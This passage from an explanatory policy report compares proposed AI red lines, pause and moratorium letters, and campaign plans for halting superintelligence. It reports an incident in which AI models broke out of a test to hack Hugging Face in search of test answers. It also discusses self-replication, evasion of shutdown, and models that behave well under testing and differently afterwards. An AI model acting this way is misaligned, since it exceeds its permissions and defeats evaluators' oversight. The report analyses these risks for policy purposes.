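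The examples have also changed. In the CIVICUS interview, Gabriel Wang, a data scientist at the civil-society organisation AI4NGO, described eight. The website now has ten, and the additions, on children's safety and mass persuasion, closely resemble lines from the London workshop. The organisers sort them into uses and behaviours:

| Example on the Global Call's website | Kind | What would stay legal |
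|---|---|---|
| Giving AI nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions | Use | AI advice to human commanders |
| Autonomous weapons that kill people | Use | Weapons under meaningful human control, with clear accountability |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | Targeted surveillance, presumably |
| Passing AI off as a human | Use | AI that discloses what it is |
| Child sexual abuse material and manipulation of minors | Use | Child-facing AI that has passed an impact assessment and stays under monitoring |
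| Superhuman persuasion of large populations | Use | Persuasive systems that nobody uses for mass manipulation |
| Cyberattack agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Controlled release, presumably to defenders |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | No stated exception |
| Self-replication or significant self-improvement | Behaviour | Both, with explicit human authorisation |
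| Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | Behaviour | Systems with a reliable way to stop them |

Nearly every line depends on a qualifier such as "meaningful" or "explicit", and diplomats would probably spend most of their time on those words. The shutdown line, which the organisers took from the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, covers both systems that evade shutdown by their own actions and systems that have no off-switch. The organisers kept three of the Beijing scientists' five lines, those on replication, weapons and cyberattacks, but not the two on power-seeking and deception, which are harder to measure. None of the ten lines would prevent the mass unemployment listed as a danger in the call.

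Superintelligence is also missing. When a commenter on the launch post asked why, an organiser replied that the red line on self-improvement would cover its precursors. The commenter was not satisfied, because AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models, and a human who merely approved each step might hardly slow them down. Experts at the London workshop similarly said that AI-driven self-improvement has already begun and is continuous, so any limit will look arbitrary.

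The organisers see signs of agreement on what to ban. They have held six workshops in five countries since the launch, and they report that the same six risk areas came up independently at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is modest evidence of agreement, because the organisers chose the guests and had already published examples covering most of these areas. The London participants also discussed AI control of critical infrastructure and the use of AI in courts and policing, which are not among the six.

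### Three borderline cases

A hard case can show whether a red line would work as a rule. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its systems running, and the agent makes a nightly backup that includes its own files. This violates the Beijing wording even if someone approved the backup, because no human assisted the agent. Under the Global Call's wording, it depends on whether a general instruction to keep things running counts as "explicit human authorization". Russell and his co-authors have a broader wording still, which would forbid systems to "autonomously create copies of themselves". But their concern was that copies could help a system evade shutdown, and a stored backup that never runs doesn't do that.

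The meaning of "itself" is also unclear. Most agents combine a large language model, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, with software that lets it use tools and store notes. The model usually stays on its developer's servers, so copying the notes does not copy the model. But developers often let an agent share work by starting more sessions of the same model, which creates more running copies without anyone approving each one. A narrower clause would fit the danger better. It could forbid a system to place a runnable copy of its model on computers outside its operator's control unless a named person had approved that copy. The backup would be legal, but an agent that moved itself to a rented server would breach the rule. An agent could still get round the rule by persuading an employee to approve the copy, a tactic the London participants foresaw.

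The second case is a voice clone that announces itself as AI. The Global Call would allow it, because it would ban only systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human. The companion article has a stricter ban on uses. It forbids anyone to direct an AI system to impersonate a person, because this enables fraud and damages reputations. Read literally, this covers a film studio that has an actor's permission, and perhaps a patient who has lost her voice and speaks through a copy of it. The article's limit on system behaviour is milder, since a system must not mislead people into believing that it is human.

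These wordings address two different wrongs: passing a machine off as a human, which disclosure prevents, and borrowing a particular person's identity, for which that person's consent matters more. None of the wordings mentions consent. Disclosure is also easy to defeat, for example by disclosing only once at the start of a long call or by cutting the disclosure out of a recording. A ban on all impersonation would fail Russell's test of obvious wrongness, and a ban on undisclosed impersonation needs detailed rules on how and when to disclose. Impersonation therefore looks more like a regulated use than a red line.

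The third case is nuclear early warning. An AI system combines satellite and radar data, reports that an attack is probably under way and recommends a response. Officers pass the report to a head of state, who decides. Nobody has delegated launch authority, so the system appears not to cross the line. It would also be consistent with the 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese heads of state that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the organisers cite as a precedent. But a leader with only minutes to decide may have only the machine's assessment to go on. The London participants worried that AI would shorten decision times until human oversight meant little, and that outsiders could never tell whether an officer was thinking or just "rubber-stamping".

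In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because an attack with so few missiles made no sense and ground radar showed nothing. Protecting such judgement would take rules requiring a separate source of evidence, access to the raw data and a minimum time for review. Verifying compliance would require access to some of a state's most secret systems. The red line against delegating launch authority is worth having because it is clear and the two states have already accepted its core, but it does little to reduce the danger of a person launching on a false alarm.

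### Vagueness and verification

Critics object that the red lines are worded so loosely that they will ban either harmless things or nothing. In the discussion of the launch post, one commenter pointed out that evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by copying and varying them, already replicate, and that some industrial control systems run without stopping. Someone replied that people can shut down any such system with a few commands or by cutting the power. This is a reasonable account of what the organisers mean, but it is not yet in the wording.

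*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes that regulators define one boundary below which a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another above which it is clearly unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. For self-replication, a backup on the operator's own servers would be acceptable, unapproved copies on outside computers would be unacceptable, and extra sessions of the same model would fall somewhere in between. The method seems to work there because copying is an identifiable act. It works less well for power-seeking, because the article's suggested definition, an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", would cover an agent that downloads a useful program.

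An arbitrary threshold can work. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was arbitrary, and it worked because both sides could measure explosions. For AI, measurement is a harder problem than choosing the threshold.

The organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate. A commenter objected that the convention has no verification measures and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. An organiser replied that the team knew this, which was why the call mentions enforcement and verification, and offered to look into adding a caveat to the website. The website still cites the convention without a caveat, but it now also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

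For AI, the campaigners would put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do with nuclear power plants. The companion article concedes that developers "probably" cannot prove compliance for many systems built on large language models, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Testing a sample of prompts does not rule out that an attacker will find one that works. The article concludes that if developers cannot show that a system is safe, they must design a different kind of system.

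Applied strictly, this standard would keep many of today's chatbots off the market until researchers found new ways to build them. That would be close to a moratorium, which is hard to reconcile with the organisers' claim that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. At a UN side event that week, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society asked whether red lines would stop innovation. The physicist Anthony Aguirre answered that unregulated development is not the same as progress, according to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM. His answer is a good reply to objections to banning help with bioweapons, but it would not satisfy a company that had to withdraw its main product.

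States could accept weaker evidence than mathematical proof. The Beijing scientists would have let developers rely on rigorous testing instead, and the London participants strongly supported tests by independent evaluators before a model's release. They also wanted developers to make tamper-proof records of a model's abilities and limits, so that nobody could quietly change it after that. States could start such a regime with existing methods. But the same participants warned that a model may behave well during a test and pursue other goals afterwards, in which case an inspector could certify a system that later crosses a red line.

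## Pace, pause, moratorium and prohibition

Campaigners, politicians and journalists use "moratorium", "pause", "ban" and, since 2026, "pacing" loosely. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered a call to prohibit superintelligence under the heading "Bipartisan Coalition for Superintelligence Moratorium". In July 2026 AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI, but *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story on ABC11's website, presented this as a request to slow down now. In November the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked Congress in a single sentence to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

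Pacing slows an activity without necessarily stopping it. A pause is a short halt that developers carry out themselves. A moratorium, which governments usually impose, lasts until a date or until stated conditions are met. A prohibition has no end date, although it can include conditions for lifting it. When the conditions are met, a moratorium lapses, whereas a prohibition stays in force until somebody lifts it.

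Three open letters contain examples of all four, because the signers of the 2023 letter asked for a pause and, failing that, a moratorium.

| Demand | What stops | For whom | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, by their own choice | At least six months | Presumably the date, once shared safety protocols exist |
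| Moratorium (March 2023, as a fallback) | The same training | The same laboratories, by government order | Not stated | Not stated |
| Prohibition (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | No end date | A decision to lift it, after two conditions are met |
| Pacing (July 2026) | Nothing yet | Companies at the frontier, if governments ever use the tools | Not stated | Not stated |

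### The pause letter of March 2023

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had come out about two weeks earlier. The signers wanted laboratories to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, in a way that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors. Companies could keep selling their existing products and training smaller models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request applied to "a very small pool of actors".

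During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers asked for "at least" six months, which set no maximum, and did not explain what should happen if the protocols were unfinished by then. If the laboratories had to finish the protocols before resuming, the demand was for an indefinite halt, because nobody knew how to meet such a standard for a large language model. If the protocols were only a hope, the laboratories could have resumed in September with nothing settled. The institute conceded in its FAQs that its other proposed measures, such as new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm, would take longer than six months, but it hoped the pause would help to direct political will towards them.

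In one sentence, the letter's signers asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. They did not say which governments, under what law or for how long. Later campaigners developed this demand further. PauseAI, a protest group, proposed a treaty, and in 2026 rights groups called for a moratorium on frontier AI.

The institute's main precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had halted some of these experiments, and at the conference they agreed on rules for resuming most of them, so the halt ended as its organisers intended. However, the biologists had proposed the halt themselves and few had a product to sell, whereas the 2023 signers were mostly asking other people to stop in the middle of a commercial race.

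Test results can also trigger a pause. *Coordinated Pausing: An Evaluation-Based Coordination Scheme for Frontier AI Developers* proposes that a developer stop work when testing shows that its model has dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then stop related work, and all of them would resume once adequate safeguards existed. The paper notes that earlier calls for a moratorium were not linked to such tests. It also cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This kind of pause has a clearer beginning and end than the one in the March letter, but it depends on tests that were still at an early stage in 2023.

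### What happened after six months

The pause did not happen. *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (Axios, 2023) reported that by September 2023 work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that companies and consumers had instead adopted AI faster.

Six months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed what had happened since: the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown widespread public concern. These events followed the letter, but the EU had been working on its law since 2021, and ChatGPT's success had already put AI on politicians' agendas. Axios claimed, more modestly and more plausibly, that the letter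 had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also considered the letter a success, mainly because it had brought such fears into the mainstream. But his demand had changed. He told The Guardian, as The Decoder reported, that models more powerful than the existing ones should be on hold "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards". This conditional moratorium removes the ambiguity about what happens after six months, but it depends entirely on the standards. Tegmark thought that agreeing on them would "naturally cause the pause", since developers who could not meet them would have to stop.

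### Present harms

Many AI researchers objected to the letter for reasons that had little to do with its six-month limit. Its reference list begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, all of whom rejected the letter. In a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they argued that the signers had ignored harms that companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking people's data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. They blamed this on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present choices. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them accountable for what their products generate.

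According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said the focus on hypothetical risks distracted from regulation people needed immediately. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, pointed out that a pause on new models does nothing about models already in use. They gave the example of workers who were paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic content for ChatGPT.

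The institute replied in its FAQs that it too found these harms deeply concerning, that the two sets of concerns were "not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and US action against misleading claims about AI. The critics overstated their case in places. DAIR's statement said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, yet praised its proposal to watermark synthetic media, which the statement itself lists as a harm. The letter also asks for auditing and liability.

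Even so, the reply does not fully answer the objection. The pause was the main demand, and it offered nothing to an underpaid content moderator or an artist whose work a company had used without permission. The critics also worried that the letter would draw attention away from present harms, which could happen even if the two policies were logically compatible. It is difficult to tell whether it did. The EU tightened its law in the same months, which is weak evidence that it did not.

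The critics' description of loss of control as science fiction has held up less well. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models had exploited an unknown software flaw during an internal test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models had apparently been looking for the answers to the test. Loss of control is therefore no longer hypothetical, although this incident was a long way from human extinction. The incident also supports DAIR's principle that builders are responsible, since OpenAI had chosen to run the test with reduced refusals.

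Kapoor and Narayanan objected to containment on different grounds. They argued that language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, that the know-how is widespread, and that a model in GPT-3's class could already run on a 2020 laptop. This objection is weak against a six-month halt for a few companies working beyond GPT-4, but serious against a lasting moratorium, because each year more developers could afford to build models beyond the same limit.

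### Who would lift the prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls in one sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". The statement has no addressee and no procedure for lifting the ban. Its wording makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the prohibition after both were met.

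The signers did not say who would judge the conditions. The UN's new scientific panel on AI is probably the nearest candidate for judging scientific consensus, but states would first have to decide whose opinion counted. Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for companies that want to build superintelligence, and excluding them would leave a less informed panel. States would also need a number, or some other test, to define "broad".

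The word "will" makes the first condition harder to meet, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that every developer would use it. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats the demand with one change. It requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", as reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. A panel of scientists could reasonably judge whether that is possible, but whether companies will act safely also depends on law and enforcement, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

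Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or an opinion poll. The institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the statement's position and 5% support for the status quo, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. These figures suggest that the condition was far from met in 2025, but poll results can change quickly and depend on how the question is phrased. A bigger difficulty is deciding whose public counts. Superintelligence built in one country would affect everyone, so a vote only there would hardly satisfy the others. Yet requiring consent everywhere would give any state a veto, and some governments do not allow their citizens to answer freely.

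### Pacing without slowing down yet

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. By 2 August, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, according to Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that society may need "the option to buy time" if AI starts doing the work of AI researchers. Companies believe they could be close to building such AI, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers say that no company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it, and that there are no tools for slowing everyone at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared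 this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating, but each has a reason to defect whatever the other does.

The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown or a halt. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that this was its main strength, because people could support preparing for a slowdown while disagreeing about whether to begin one.

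The signers disagreed about slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. The number of signatures therefore shows how many employees supported having the option to slow down, but is poor evidence of how many wanted to use it.

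Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter had been softened too much. He objected to its opening promise of "a dramatically better future", arguing that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would close it at once. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the letter's reasons for buying time, could do anything against a superintelligence that improves itself. If he is right, extra time helps only if people use it to avoid building such a system, a use the letter allows for but does not mention.

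The letter does not list the tools either. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, wanted to start with domestic transparency about training runs and companies' internal use of models, then build the capacity for verifiable international coordination. This order is sensible because governments cannot slow AI development without being able to measure it.

Others soon went beyond preparing for a slowdown and asked for one. In September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to agree among themselves on a pacing framework that would last until safety had moved ahead of capability (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Nine days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow capability development until safety research catches up. *10 Ways AI Labs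 Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) describes the essay as a new phase in the debate. Both proposals include a condition for ending the slowdown, which the July letter lacks, although it would be hard to tell when safety research had caught up.

### Hard cases

The letter permitted companies to train models slightly less powerful than GPT-4 during the six-month pause. Mitchell complained that "more powerful than GPT4" was unclear, and the institute suggested using training compute as a proxy. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders could not have calculated the limit. Diomidis Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the limit would hold OpenAI in place while other companies, including some whose staff had signed, trained up to its level. The institute had argued that six months was too short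 for others to catch up. That may be true of countries that were far behind, but the closest rivals would still have gained ground.

The 2025 prohibition would also allow a model just short of superintelligence, but this limit is much harder to identify. Regulators can calculate training compute in advance, but they can tell whether a system outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks only after someone has built and tested it, which is too late for a ban on development. In practice, regulators would have to stop developers at an earlier point, and the statement doesn't set one.

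Pacing has a related problem with companies just behind the frontier. If the leading company slows to half speed while a rival one year behind continues at full speed, the rival closes the gap by half a year every year and catches up after two years. The pacing would then have to cover both companies and any others that had caught up.

The next case is a narrow system that exceeds every human in one field. Chess programs have done so for decades, and nobody considers them dangerous. A superintelligence prohibition would not cover them, and the 2023 pause would do so only if their training used more compute than GPT-4's. A system that exceeds every human in AI research also falls outside the definition of superintelligence, because it might be poor at law or at writing novels, yet it could be the quickest way to build a superintelligence. A court would have to decide whether creating it counts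 as "development of superintelligence". The 2026 declaration covers part of this gap with a separate ban on designing systems that "autonomously self-improve". *Pacing the Frontier* fits the case best, because its signers want to be able to slow automated AI research.

The last case is a company that keeps improving a model after training. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2023 that connecting models to tools and other software already mattered more than making them larger. The March letter covers only training, and the institute explicitly exempted the use of products already on the market, so a company could have kept improving its existing model throughout the pause. Even further training might have been allowed, depending on how regulators counted compute. If the limit is 100 units and a company trains a model with 95, ten later rounds of one unit each bring the total to 105, although no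 single run exceeds the limit.

By 2026 much of the improvement in AI came from AI doing engineering work. Willison cites Anthropic's use of its own coding tool to write 80% of its code, and an OpenAI model that had cut the cost of running the company's systems by 20%. Neither is a training run. A ban on superintelligence is defined by the result, so it would in principle cover improvements of every kind, but inspectors would find it very difficult to monitor ordinary software work inside a company. Developers outside the company can also improve a model if its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are public. Microsoft and 234 other companies published a letter defending open weights four days before *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI signed that letter and also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, though it is hard to see how governments could slow work on a model that anyone can download.

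### Which demands need an international agreement

None of the three letters contains treaty text, such as a clause that binds states, a method of verification or a consequence for breach. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement do not mention a treaty or any other international agreement.

The six-month pause needed a treaty least. Nearly all the companies that could train beyond GPT-4 in 2023 were American, so a voluntary deal or a US government order might have been enough for six months. A deal between companies has a legal problem, because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this when he signed the 2026 letter, and lawyers were advising AI companies on it by November. A government order would avoid this problem.

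The prohibition on superintelligence needs an international agreement, because a ban in one country, with no end date, would give rival countries plenty of time to catch up. The two conditions for lifting it also make little sense unless states agree on how to judge them. If each government decided for itself, the first to declare the conditions met would restart the race.

The United States could begin work alone on the monitoring and verification tools that pacing needs, but using them would take an agreement with at least one rival, though not necessarily with the whole world. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. A two-country deal would be much easier to negotiate than a UN treaty, but *Pacing the Frontier* does not outline one.

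The letter was addressed only to the US government. In August, *STATEMENT* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, endorsed it while arguing for mandatory rules, which the letter's signers had not requested. In *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute after world leaders discussed AI at the UN in September, Anthony Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted practical solutions. President Trump opposed both pacing and binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode recorded after the November 2026 elections, Rob Wiblin calculated that overriding Trump's veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. He doubted that Congress had the votes for a law strong enough to slow the race, and expected that to change only after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He guessed that the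 public slogan would then be "ban superintelligence", because it is easier to explain.

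## Advocacy groups' plans for halting superintelligence

Several campaign groups have gone beyond open letters and described how an international halt would work, including thresholds, agencies and laboratories, though they have not written full treaty text. PauseAI, a protest group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants everyone to stop development now. In the same year, three researchers proposed that a single international laboratory should continue while everyone else stopped. ControlAI published a three-phase plan in 2024. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, would start the halt only if a model proved too dangerous.

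### PauseAI's global pause

PauseAI (2024) asked governments to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and societies can keep them under democratic control. Any country could begin at once, and the group thought the United States, or even California alone, should do so because nearly all the leading companies were there. But it did not expect any country or company to pause for long while rivals continued, so a lasting pause had to be global. It proposed that leaders agree a treaty at one of the AI summits that had started at Bletchley Park, and that every UN member state sign it.

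PauseAI's proposed treaty would create an agency similar to the IAEA. Developers would need its approval before releasing a model and before training any model above a certain size. PauseAI suggested one billion parameters (weights), which is a very low threshold, since OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019.

A much stricter rule would apply to general-purpose systems with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. Developers could train these only if their safety "can be guaranteed". Because any one criterion is enough, a company with very efficient algorithms could not avoid the rule by using less compute to build a model stronger than GPT-4. Applying the capability criterion requires predicting a model's capabilities before it exists. PauseAI conceded that this is hard and that the criterion may be difficult to enforce,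 according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

The group also considered what to do when ordinary computers become able to train a superintelligence. It suggested that governments limit the publication of more efficient training methods and, if necessary, hold back improvements in chips. These measures would censor part of academic computer science and restrain the whole semiconductor industry, which goes much further than the pause at a few companies that supporters signed up for. They follow from the plan, though, because a training limit meant to last for decades would fail once ordinary computers could do the training.

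By February 2025 three summits had passed without a binding result. PauseAI (2025) then asked for a new treaty-making process that was fast, had the support of all countries and could not be vetoed by any single country. It is hard to see how this would work, since a treaty does not bind states that stay out and PauseAI itself called the involvement of the United States and China crucial. In *Pause World*, Holly Elmore, who leads the group's US branch, describes a more realistic start. She argues that a treaty between those two countries alone would remove some of the pressure to build recklessly and would be a strong base for expanding the pause.

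The 2025 version also dropped the comparison with GPT-4 and instead used a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That was about GPT-4's score. The new criterion is easier to check, but several companies already had models above it, some of them free to download, and a developer who wanted to avoid the rule could train a model to answer badly. PauseAI also began to call the pause "temporary", although it kept a warning that if nobody can solve the problem of controlling such systems, "we should never allow" their training. PauseAI (2026) adds that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system even if it were safe, and could object to the instructions or values its makers had given it.

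PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also proposes a second route in case a treaty fails, which is to lobby the companies that supply AI chips and the governments with influence over them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI believes that the entire industry would have to pause if any one of the three stopped. This overstates the effect, because chips already in data centres would go on working, so a supply stop would slow the growth of training runs for some years before it ended them.

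The usual objection to a pause now is that it is too early. The Existential Risk Observatory raised it in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, noting that the missing pieces of human-level AI may take a long time to arrive and that AI can do a lot of good in the meantime. PauseAI invokes the precautionary principle, arguing that nobody can predict the date and that a significant chance of disaster soon is reason enough to act. That is a fair argument for stopping the most advanced training, but a weaker one for an approval system that starts at a billion parameters.

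Another objection is that a pause could not be verified. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) argues that knowledge cannot be uninvented once it has spread, and that governments should control AI's most dangerous uses instead of trying to stop its development. PauseAI would have inspectors track chips, electricity use and data centres, and would reward whistleblowers. This is a reasonable reply as long as dangerous models need many chips, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what a model can do.

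### One laboratory for the whole world

PauseAI would give no developer a privileged position. By contrast, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that MAGIC be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a global moratorium for everyone else. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do.

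The plan starts with national moratoriums in the United States and a small group of other countries that host most of the leading developers. These countries would then write a treaty establishing the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Hausenloy and colleagues suggested two compute thresholds. Developers would face audits and reporting duties at home above the lower one, and training above the higher one would be illegal outside MAGIC. In 2023, they thought the ban should start at about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what Google had used to train PaLM.

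Cloud companies would enforce the ban by refusing to run larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues argued that this would need no new domestic monitoring, because these companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. But a firm like Google, which trains its models in its own data centres, would in effect be policing itself. The plan therefore also includes a directory of advanced chips. Members would stop exporting chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules, though this sanction would work only while few countries can make such chips.

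Researchers inside the facility would first experiment with models at about GPT-4's level and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to stronger systems; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, which the consortium could share with all its members at almost no cost. General-purpose systems would follow once MAGIC judged them controllable.

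The obvious danger of MAGIC is its monopoly, since whoever controlled it would have the world's most powerful AI and no competitor. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted members to share the benefits equitably and argued that open membership would be better than the present situation, in which a few companies make the decisions in private. But they accepted that security might require limiting the most advanced research to a smaller group, and suggested that countries would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety. Most members would then give up their own development without being able to see what that group was doing. The paper contains no voting rules or other checks on the group.

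The security measures could make abuse harder to detect. Scientists would work in separate compartments, have their private lives monitored and face prison for disclosing secrets. These rules are a sensible way to stop a model from leaking, but they would also discourage employees from warning the public if the institution began to misuse its position.

Hausenloy and colleagues were more concerned that a single laboratory would be slow to find safety methods, since many independent teams usually find them faster. They proposed a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. If different governments ran the laboratories, the network would also help with the monopoly, but every extra site is another place from which a model could leak.

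Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper with two others, restated its proposal the same autumn in *Taking control*, this time with a global compute cap that would let MAGIC do its research without a race. A few weeks later, he and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which set the threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the MAGIC paper's figure. Miotti later founded ControlAI, whose 2024 plan keeps a joint international laboratory but would set it up only after a long ban.

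### A Narrow Path

Miotti wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Dave Kasten, James Newport and Tolga Bilge, who organised the 2023 treaty letter. The plan has three phases, numbered from zero.

**Phase 0, Safety.** Countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions intended to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. According to the blogger starship006 (2024), these policies are meant to prevent four kinds of AI system: those that improve other AI systems, those that can break out of the computers they run on, those with unbounded abilities, and those general enough to reach a superhuman level across tasks. National regulators would license developers, mostly based on compute, and could shut down training runs, permanently withdraw licences and prosecute individuals.

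In **Phase 1 (Stability)**, international institutions would keep the national controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret development by a government or private group. These institutions would include GUARD, a joint research project on making advanced AI safe.

With those institutions in place, **Phase 2, Flourishing**, would have researchers develop a science of intelligence and ways to measure it, so that engineers could design safe systems from the start. *A Narrow Path* calls the goal "transformative AI under human control".

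In the MAGIC paper, the timing of more powerful AI depends on the laboratory's success. Under ControlAI's plan, countries would first make sure that nobody could build a superintelligence, then conduct joint research with those restrictions in place. The drawback is that national governments would have to take the most difficult political step, restricting their own companies, before there were international institutions to assure them that their rivals were doing the same.

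Critics have objected most to the ban on AI that improves AI. One of them, starship006, thought it was costly, likely to be unpopular and of little use beyond the other three conditions. ControlAI answered that most computer programs would be unaffected, because its rule covers only "found systems", meaning AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. That answer does not go far enough, because mathematical optimisation produces the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI model. The ban would now be more expensive than when ControlAI proposed it, but it would also prevent more. It has become easier to defend since 2024 because it targets the automated AI development that worried the signers of the July 2026 letter.

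China poses a further problem because the plan depends on regulators who are independent of politicians, and China's regulators answer to ministries led by the Communist Party. Local officials also have reasons to protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Competent central inspectors working alongside an international agency, as in China's civil nuclear industry, would probably be a better model for the treaty than formal independence.

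ControlAI has campaigned more on some of the three phases than on others. Since September 2025 it has promoted a prohibition on superintelligence, which corresponds to Phase 0 and is much easier to explain to a member of parliament than a science of intelligence.

### A halt that waits for a trigger

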